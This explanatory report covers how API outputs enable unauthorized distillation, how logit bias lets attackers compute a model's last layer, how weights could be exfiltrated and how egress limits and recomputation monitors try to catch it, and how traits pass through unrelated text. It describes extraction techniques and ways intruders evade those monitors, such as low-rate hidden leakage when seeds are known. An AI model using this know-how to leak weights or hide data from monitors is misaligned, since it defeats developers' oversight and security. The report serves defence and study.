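# How a model's outputs let others copy it, and the checks meant to catch this

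## What a model's outputs reveal about the model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. Customers never get the model itself. But each reply carries some information about the model that produced it, and anyone who collects enough replies can train a second model to produce similar ones. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation. The first model is called the teacher and the second the student.

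Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner, who heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, says large AI companies routinely distill their own best models into cheaper ones. Google, for example, distills larger Gemini models into its Gemini Flash models. Distillation becomes a problem when someone distills a model without its developer's permission, which US companies and government agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing on a large scale.

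Lost revenue is one reason for developers to object to copying. Another is that the student model can gain the teacher's skills without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post, gives the example of someone who distills a model's hacking skills and then uses the student for attacks that the teacher would have refused to help with.

### Weights, tokens and logits

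A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model computes. Toner puts the file of weights for a leading model at several terabytes. The architecture is how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Developers of closed models publish neither the weights nor the architecture. They also keep the model's hidden reasoning private, and they cannot list every habit of behaviour that an outsider might learn by watching the model at scale. All of this is private model information.

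Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. At each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next position.

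Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "Take the tablets with". Let the logits be 2 for "water", 1 for "food" and 0 for "milk". The formula turns these into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Someone reading the reply sees only one word, most likely "water", and can't tell that the model gave "food" a much higher probability than "milk".

### How the student learns

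Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the student's predictions fit the teacher's output. Small repeated changes to the student's weights then push the loss down. The usual loss for distillation is cross-entropy. Write $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities, $p_S$ for the student's, $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the reply up to position $t$. With access to the teacher's full probabilities, the loss is

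$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. With access to text only, the inner sum collapses to the single token $y_t$ that the teacher happened to produce:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

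Averaged over many draws from the teacher, the two losses agree. On any one draw they can differ a lot. Take a student that starts with no opinion and gives each of the three tokens one third. The push that training exerts on each of the student's logits is the target minus the student's current probability:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Push from full probabilities | Push from one sampled "water" |
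|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.665 | +0.332 | +0.667 |
| food | 0.245 | −0.089 | −0.333 |
| milk | 0.090 | −0.243 | −0.333 |

The full probabilities push "milk" down more than "food", as they should. The sampled word pushes both down equally because it doesn't show which of them came second. About one time in eleven, the teacher would sample "milk", which would push the student towards the worst of the three options. Someone with only sampled text would have to send the same prompt roughly 1,850 times to estimate the 24.5% for "food" to within about one percentage point, while a single reply that includes the probabilities gives the exact figure.

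Copiers use text mostly because it is what they can get. Jiang (2026) notes in *DistillGuard* that distillation through an API usually has to work without logits. It still works because a copier doesn't need to repeat one prompt 1,850 times. The copier sends thousands of different prompts once each, and the noise averages out over similar contexts. Stanford's Alpaca, one of the early examples Jiang lists, started from an open 7-billion-parameter model and learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had generated.

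LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that "distillation" traditionally often meant training on the teacher model's probabilities, but now also covers training on prompts and replies, training on reasoning traces where these are available, and using a strong model to judge a weaker one's attempts.

### What each kind of output teaches

A model can give a user quite different kinds of output. The table shows what a user might receive after asking a model to repair a program that fails a test, ordered from least to most useful for training a student model.

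| Output | What it holds in this case | What a student can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The corrected code | Which solution goes with which problem |
| Reasoning summary | A few lines: the date parser looked suspicious, the fault was a time zone | The outline of the route |
| Agent trajectory | Every file the model opened, every command it ran, each test result, a failed edit and its correction | Which action to take in which situation |
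| Full reasoning trace | The model's working text, with the guesses it raised and dropped | Why one step followed another |
| Logits | A score for every token that could have stood at each position | The alternatives, and how close each one came |

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Providers of closed models now generally withhold the trace or show a summary instead. A withheld trace is called protected reasoning. Some providers send it to the user's software in encrypted form, a design that failed in 2026.

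Jiang tested what a student loses when it gets only the first row of this table, the final answer without any working. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the student was a smaller model of the same family. Jiang collected the teacher's replies to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, coding and general instructions, then trained one student on the full replies and another on replies with the working removed. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the first student scored 67.8% and the second 31.4%. Removing the working did not lower the score on Python programming problems, where the first student scored 91.5% and the second 93.9%. Jiang guesses that code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the solution.

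In mathematics, the second student ended up worse than it had been before any distillation, so training on the bare answers harmed it, perhaps by teaching it to skip steps. When Jiang scored the teacher's stripped replies, accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Removing the working from a finished solution should not change whether the answer is right, so a fall that large suggests that the stripping also spoiled many correct answers. If so, part of the student's loss comes from bad data rather than missing reasoning. The working in this experiment was ordinary visible text, since Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate thinking mode.

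An internal OpenAI study compared training on reasoning summaries with training on full reasoning traces. Researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student model. One learned from what users normally see, which is final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions, while the other also had the teacher model's exact reasoning traces. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that students trained with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks after the first round of training. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets a reward for success. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the version without exact traces then did better at every amount of computation tested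 except the highest.

That second finding matters for the whole ranking, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) extends it. The paper argues that a realistic copier keeps training the student after it has learned to imitate the teacher. When reinforcement learning was added, data easily available from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. The paper concludes that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. A summary of the reasoning might well reveal that much.

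So the table ranks outputs by how much a student model can learn from imitating them, for a given number of queries. This ranking does not determine how good the student can eventually become. Still, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes a statement in which Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillers. OpenAI's first-round result is consistent with that, but both companies are describing an asset they want to protect.

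The placements of trajectories and logits are matters of judgement. OpenAI's study gives no separate value for trajectories because its baseline mixed tool interactions with summaries, and a student model meant to work as an agent could find a trajectory more useful than a trace that contains only reasoning. Logits come last on the assumption that they accompany the text, since a student would learn very little about how to solve a problem from the logits for a bare "42".

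### Why agents expose more than chatbots

A chatbot's user sees a question and an answer. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the state of the task, issues a tool call (such as opening a file, running a test or searching for a phrase), and uses the result to determine the next step. The record of these steps is called the agent trajectory. Often the user's own software executes the calls on the user's machine. The provider cannot hide those calls, because the software needs them to run the tools.

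Each turn of the loop is a training example. A repair that takes forty tool calls shows forty decisions, each with the situation that led to it. The order of the calls reveals the model's plan, and the choice between searching the code and running it shows how the model picks its tools. The failed edit may be the most useful part, because a student model trained only on finished solutions has no example of what to do in a half-broken state, and its own mistakes will soon put it in one. The copier can often tell which trajectories are worth keeping by checking whether the tests pass at the end.

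The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, lists agentic coding and tool use among the common targets in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (23 February 2026). According to the Forum, copiers who target these skills want to transfer the ability to carry out a full task as well as the reasoning. The Forum also warns that the student may end up with strong coding skills but little or none of the teacher's safety training. If Jiang is right that code contains its own reasoning, hiding the reasoning trace protects agentic coding less than it protects mathematics.

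### Copying behaviour and recovering weights

A student model imitates the teacher's behavior but has its own weights, usually fewer, and may have a different architecture. Its developer sees how the teacher responds to the kinds of prompt in the training data, and can only hope that those habits carry over to other kinds. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot be used to steal an entire model. It helps a developer speed up or skip some phases of building one, mainly by supplying training data. A thief with the weights file would have the model itself, and could run and modify it at will.

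An attacker can also try to recover a model's weights by treating its replies as equations and solving for the unknown numbers. This requires exact scores and some knowledge of how the last step of the calculation works, whereas distillation requires only text and standard training tools. So far, this method has recovered only a small part of production models, the final layer that produces the logits.

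Sources disagree about how much distillation adds to a finished model. Toner found its contribution unclear from public information, and thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones. Five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of those companies' development strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the collecting, but the volume of data a company gathers is weak evidence of how much the data improved its model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model without the data and comparing the two, which only the accused companies can do.

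### Permission

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. Authorized distillation happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence, and those doing it may have access to the teacher model's probabilities or internal activations. In adversarial distillation, the copier typically has only the outputs, gets them through covert or indirect access, and often breaks the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses a similar definition, which requires the use of outputs to be both systematic and unauthorized.

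The Forum describes five ways of extracting what a copier needs:

- Ask the model to write out its reasoning on hard problems, and store each prompt, answer and chain of thought together.
- Give the model a draft chain of thought and ask for criticism and improvements, which show how it would structure the reasoning itself.
- Use the model as a grader, and ask it to explain its criteria and how it weighs them.
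- Have the student and the teacher answer the same prompts, train a third model to tell their answers apart, and reward the student for answers that the third model cannot distinguish from the teacher's.
- Feed the model chosen prompts and keep the replies as synthetic training data.

The Forum stresses that every one of these also has benign uses. A pupil might ask for the steps of a proof, a researcher with thousands of essays to mark might ask for a grade with reasons, and a company might generate synthetic data for a purpose that competes with nobody. Jiang goes further and says that, from the API's side, a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one, though this is less true of ten thousand queries from the same source than of a single query.

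The line between permitted and forbidden distillation is not very sharp either. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, mentions that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. Academics distill commercial models for research, which Toner says people largely accept as long as the result does not compete with the teacher. *The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, whose author has worked on the open Olmo models, calls the use of closed APIs for distillation a long-standing grey area and says that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed models. Elon Musk conceded in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent. Whether a distillation is adversarial depends on contracts and on what the buyer means to do with the text, neither of which can be determined from a model's reply.

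### Where a check can sit

A provider can look for copying at five points, and the evidence available differs at each.

A classifier (a smaller model that sorts traffic into allowed and suspicious) can check each request on its own before the main model answers. It can catch a blunt demand for hidden reasoning, but it will have trouble with a polite request for the steps of a proof.

A provider can inspect each reply before the user receives it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI added checks that detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning. These checks can catch a leak even when the prompt looked innocent, but they don't stop someone from copying the model using its ordinary answers.

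Patterns across accounts can reveal copying that single exchanges don't. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the US agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use without human pauses, new subscriptions that hit their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. Copiers try to avoid detection by spreading their traffic across several providers and through a proxy network, a large set of accounts that relays requests and hides who is asking, so the agencies also want companies to share what they find. This check catches copying late, because a pattern takes many replies to form and the copier has already received them.

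Before launch, a developer can attack its own model and count how often the attacks expose its hidden reasoning. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. Such a test covers the attacks that the testers thought of or their automated attackers found.

The last chance to check for copying comes once the suspected student model is public, when any copying is already over. Investigators can then compare its outputs with the teacher's. One group of researchers found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued fragments of other companies' hidden reasoning in strikingly similar words, but they cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*).

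This report uses "release check" for any test a developer runs before sending a reply to a user or launching a model. Providers themselves speak of classifiers and safeguards. Release checks don't include monitoring across accounts or comparison with a suspected student model, because those methods examine outputs the developer has already released.

The usefulness of any of these checks depends on its catch rate, the share of real extraction attempts it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly flags. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably affect legitimate customers too. Even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. A check that wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate requests will flag 10,000 out of ten million, and if there are only 1,000 real attempts in the same period, at least ten out of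 eleven alarms will be false. The catch rate is harder to measure because, outside a staged test, nobody knows which attempts got through.

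## Computing part of the weights from an API's scores

Until early 2024, a customer of OpenAI's API could calculate a model's last layer of weights. The API returned scores for a few of the possible next tokens, and the calculation required gathering enough of these scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and tried it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They used only ordinary queries and some linear algebra.

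### The rank of the scores

Before a model produces a token, its earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector. The number $h$ is the model's width, or hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary and $h$ columns, and multiplying it by the hidden vector gives the logits:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $g(p)$ is its hidden vector. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers. LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers. It computes every logit from that vector, so the logits can't vary independently.

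A model with five tokens and $h = 2$ is small enough to work through by hand. Let the rows of $W$ be (2, 1) for "water", (1, 2) for "food", (0, 1) for "milk", (1, 0) for "juice" and (1, −1) for "honey". Suppose three prompts lead to the hidden vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 1). An attacker knows none of these numbers and sees only the logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
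| water | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| food | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| milk | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| juice | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| honey | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last column is the second plus twice the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns, because every column is a combination of the two columns of $W$. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker learns that the model's width is 2.

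For a real model, the logits from $n$ prompts form a matrix $Q$, and the prompts' hidden vectors form a matrix $H$. Then $Q = WH$, so the rank of $Q$ can't exceed $h$. With enough varied prompts the rank equals $h$, so the attacker keeps adding prompts until it stops growing.

The same table nearly gives away $W$ itself. Take the first two columns as a guess at the last layer. The guessed row for "water" is (3, 1), while the true one is (2, 1). The guess equals $WG$, where $G$ is a 2 × 2 matrix made of the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't find $G$, because for any invertible $G$

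$$W\,g(p) = (WG)\,(G^{-1}g(p))$$

so a model with the altered last layer and matching changes to its hidden vectors would produce exactly the same logits. Relations between tokens survive, though. In the true matrix, the row for "water" is twice the row for "juice" plus the row for "milk", and this also holds in the guess. Mathematicians would say that the attacker has $W$ up to a linear transformation.

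Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. The attacker instead uses a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into $Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction, from largest to smallest. For the toy table they are 10.3, 3.0 and 0. With rounding errors the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. The columns of $U\Sigma$ before the drop give the last layer up to a linear transformation. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values grew with each query until it levelled off at about 2,048.

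### Getting logits out of a real API

No production API that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to a token's logit to make the token more or less likely, for example to block unwanted words. With a large enough bias, a customer could push any token into the top five and see its log-probability.

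Take the prompt "Take the tablets with" from the previous section, where the logits were 2 for "water", 1 for "food" and 0 for "milk", and suppose that the API shows only the top two tokens. A customer adds a bias of 10 to "milk". The API now returns a log-probability of about −0.0005 for "milk" and −8.0005 for "water". "Milk" is ahead by 8, but 10 of that came from the customer, so its real logit is 2 below that of "water". In general, if $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities of a token $i$ with bias $B$ and of an unbiased reference token $R$, then

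$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query returns five scores, one of which serves as the reference, so it gives four new logits. Getting the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes far fewer queries than finding the whole last layer, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more than $h$ tokens on each of slightly more than $h$ prompts. For a width of $h = 1{,}024$, that is roughly 1,024² / 4, or 262,000 queries.

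### What the attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models, whose weights are public, so they could check the results. In five of them, the width it found was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768 because, the researchers found, the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. After they aligned the recovered layers with the real ones, the typical error per weight was at most 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialised model.

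They then attacked the five OpenAI models. The costs are what OpenAI charged, or would have charged, for the queries.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | kept secret | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | kept secret | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

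Finding ada's width took fewer than 2 million queries, and extracting its full layer took fewer than 20 million. For each of the two GPT-3.5 models, the researchers give upper limits of 40 million queries for the width and 400 million for the layer. They extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

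Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. Widths are usually powers of two, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that a few hundred corrupted outputs had inflated the estimate. They then guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width have about that many. The second guess is weak, as they partly concede, because a model made of many expert subnetworks could have far more parameters in total.

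They also point out that the last layer works as a signature. The possible logit vectors of two different models almost never fill the same $h$-dimensional space, so one complete set of scores can identify which known model produced it. Customers could use this to notice when a provider has quietly swapped or retrained a model. The signature wouldn't expose a distilled copy, because the student model has its own last layer.

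Neither method recovers weights from the layers before the last one. Those layers contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the calculation through them. In LLaMA 65B, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, which is only 0.4% of the model and not enough to run it. The layer's width gives a rough idea of the model's size, and its weights might help with other attacks, but the researchers saw no immediate practical consequences. They did not settle whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does. A competitor who wants a working model would probably do much better to use the same queries for distillation.

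### How providers changed their APIs

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper lists several ways to do this, and most of them take something away from customers.

Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but some customers need it to constrain what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still give them some of that control. A provider can also allow either logit bias or log-probabilities in a query, but not both. Adding enough noise to the scores works too, but may make them less useful to everybody. Another proposal is to add extra columns to the last layer after training and feed them random noise too weak to affect the text. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, look 1,024 wide.

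If an API refuses to combine logit bias with scores, an attacker can still recover the logits, but more slowly. Using logit bias alone, the attacker can raise a token's bias step by step until the model picks that token, and the bias at that point shows how far the token's logit was below the top one. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack with scores. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on this inefficiency, and argued that it protects less than it seems to, because a few logits determine all the others once an attacker has the columns of the last layer. In the toy table, an attacker who has the first two columns and sees 7 and 5 at the top of the third can solve for the multipliers, 2 and 1, and fill in the remaining 1, 3 and 2 without more queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this cuts the queries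 per prompt from 25,000 to about 800 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

Monitoring might also catch the attack, since few honest customers send millions of queries that bias one group of tokens after another. Carlini and colleagues mention this idea but note that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors of this kind. To limit biased queries per prompt, the provider would have to track queries across all accounts, because an attacker can open more than one.

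### What scores still reveal

Some commercial APIs still return scores. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which together are enough to work out the probability of any other token through repeated queries. The attacker in that paper wants the hidden prompt, the instructions that a business places before the customer's text, rather than the weights. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the scores of the top 20 tokens. The researchers trained small classifiers on top-20 scores to guess facts about the input that nobody had asked the model about. With as few as 100 training examples, the guesses were better than chance, which is a low bar but shows that the scores contain information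 beyond the model's answer.

Hiding the scores doesn't fully solve the problem if logit bias remains. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that adding the bias itself leaks information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the earlier attacks recover only differences between logits. For example, they can't distinguish (2, 1, 0) from (12, 11, 10). But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gap between neighbouring storable numbers doubles at every power of two. When a bias carries a logit past a power of two, how the sum is rounded depends on the logit's original size. With well-chosen biases, the rounding determines which of two tokens is chosen, so the chosen token reveals the constant.

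Under these conditions, Chen and Gong recovered a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, using only the identity of the chosen token. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model under each of three common open-source serving programs. They also extracted the last layer of a tiny model, 512 tokens by 64 dimensions, again up to a linear transformation. The method assumes that the server always picks the top token and computes the same scores each time for the same prompt, which a busy commercial service often doesn't. As a fix, they propose subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the customer's bias, which takes little computation. In their controlled tests, this removed every difference the attack relies on, and the model still chose the same tokens.

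### Limits on outgoing data

Someone who wants all of a model's weights has to steal the file that contains them. An attacker who controls one of the provider's servers may have access to that file, but would still have to get several terabytes out of the data center unnoticed.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Most are standard practice, such as requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Anthropic describes one measure, egress bandwidth controls, as more experimental. These controls limit how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored. Because weights are much larger than most things worth stealing, a limit that barely affects other work can greatly slow their theft. Anthropic says its systems can also block suspicious traffic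 when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

If $S$ is the size of the weights and $r$ the volume that may leave per day, the theft takes at least

$$T = \frac{S}{r}$$

days. The figures below are illustrative, since Anthropic gives none, and assume weights of 2 terabytes.

| Outgoing volume | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| No limit, on a link of 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 TB a day | 2 days |
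| 200 GB a day | 10 days |
| 20 GB a day | 100 days |

A thief who accepts a less precise copy of the weights has fewer bytes to send. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut each transfer time in the table to a quarter.

In May 2025, Anthropic called its controls preliminary and said it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It said that setting limits had already helped by forcing it to find out how data was leaving its systems. The security standard as a whole is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It does not cover states that target the company specifically, or insiders with standing access to the systems that process the weights.

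On machines that answer customers, a limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the volume of legitimate replies. Suppose a provider sends 100 million replies a day of 2 kilobytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total. An attacker who could fill all of that with weights would need ten days to send out 2 terabytes. Replies full of raw numbers would be easy to spot, but an attacker in control of the server could disguise the data as ordinary text. The provider therefore also needs a way to check whether the model really wrote the replies that were sent.

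### Checking replies by recomputation

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running some of the requests again and comparing the outputs. One of the researchers, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic.

The random numbers that decide each token come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same reply. The provider logs every request and reply with its seed, then sends a random sample to an isolated server that runs a trusted copy of the model. The server reads each prompt and logged reply in one pass, computes which token the model should have chosen at each position, and compares it with the logged token. Reading text this way is typically three to ten times faster than generating it one token at a time.

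Honest servers don't always produce matching tokens, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order when they are busy. This changes the rounding errors, which can change which token is selected when two are almost tied. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, this could happen at about 2% of positions. Their check therefore scores how plausible each token is, given the seed and a little numerical noise, and flags those that score too low.

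The main result is a bound on how much information an attacker can send without setting off the check. The attacker can convey nothing at a position where the check accepts only one token, and at most one bit where it accepts two. In a 500-token reply drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker free to choose any token could convey 16.6 bits at each position, or 8,300 bits in all. If the check accepts two tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the attacker can convey at most ten bits. The researchers call this picture simplified, since an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties. But the bound doesn't depend on guessing how the attacker will disguise the information, and few security checks have a comparable bound.

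Rinberg and colleagues found that, with the check in place, an attacker using Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, could send less than 0.5% of what they could send without it. They calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the company might have caught the intruder, or the model might be out of date.

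The false positive rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below $10^{-2}$ in one place and $10^{-2}$ per cent in another, a hundredfold difference. If the rate applies to single tokens and errors are independent, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one flagged token at a rate of 0.01%, and about 99% would at a rate of 1%. Rinberg and colleagues also leave open how a security team should combine flags from many tokens into one alarm.

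Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the earlier rule as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token the rule classes as dangerous. In their basic test, it went off on all the honest traffic in the comparison and on none of the simulated attacks. The alarm policy was their own, though it is an obvious one to try. Honest mismatches are too common for it to work, since between 41% and 87% of honest replies, depending on the model, contained at least one.

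Their alternative accumulates evidence over many replies. It looks for mismatches at positions where the top two candidates were not close, since rounding errors seldom explain those. From trusted traffic they estimate $q$, an upper limit on the share of honest replies with such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the monitor multiplies it by

$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the reply has such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a clean reply multiplies it by 0.8. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8, which is exactly 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If an intruder raises the share of mismatched replies to 40%, the evidence typically passes 200 after about 20 replies. The real monitor runs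 seven such counts with different definitions of "close" and averages them. With the alarm set at 200, the chance that honest traffic ever triggers it, however long the monitor runs, is at most 1%.

That guarantee holds only while traffic resembles the calibration traffic. If customers' queries or the serving software change, the company may have to recalibrate.

In tests on four open models, the monitor caught every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. The tests resampled one set of recorded replies many times, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on fresh traffic. Intruders who knew the seeds were harder to catch. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the monitor caught none of them within 250 replies, including one sending 0.03 bits per token. The provider should therefore keep the seeds away from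 anyone who might control the server, though the server needs the random numbers to do its work.

Leaking 2 terabytes of weights at 0.03 bits per token would take about 29 years if the provider sent 200 gigabytes of text a day and each token took four bytes. Leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key at the same rate would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 long replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say that such low rates may protect the weights but not small secrets.

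The check also works only if an intruder doesn't control the logs, the verification server or the random choice of which replies to re-run. It can't detect data that leaves by another route, such as on a stolen disk. It also can't detect the copying described earlier, because a copier collects replies that the model really generated, and those pass the comparison.

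## Traits passed on through text that looks unrelated

A model's replies can carry information that no reader would notice, even when the provider has confirmed that its model wrote every reply and that none contained anything sensitive. In July 2025, *Subliminal Learning*, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, reported that a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from text unrelated to the trait. In the paper's best-known experiment, the teacher's system prompt (the instructions placed before the user's text) told it to love owls. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

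### The number experiment

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue short lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, and trains on the remaining lists. Finally, the researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 wordings and count how often it answers "cat".

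Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the effect appeared for only a few animals, including cats and pandas. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In one control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of the teacher's replies, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano.

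The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. LoRA, a common training method, freezes the model's weight matrices and adds a low-rank correction to each (rank as used in the previous section). In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a cat prompt. A student with rank-1 corrections named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely.

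Nief and colleagues had also seen no transfer when all the weights could change, so they called the effect an artifact of LoRA. They found it weak at very low ranks too. Feng and colleagues traced that weakness to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, and it was too small for the lowest ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 500,000 different lists, a student whose weights could all change also acquired the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

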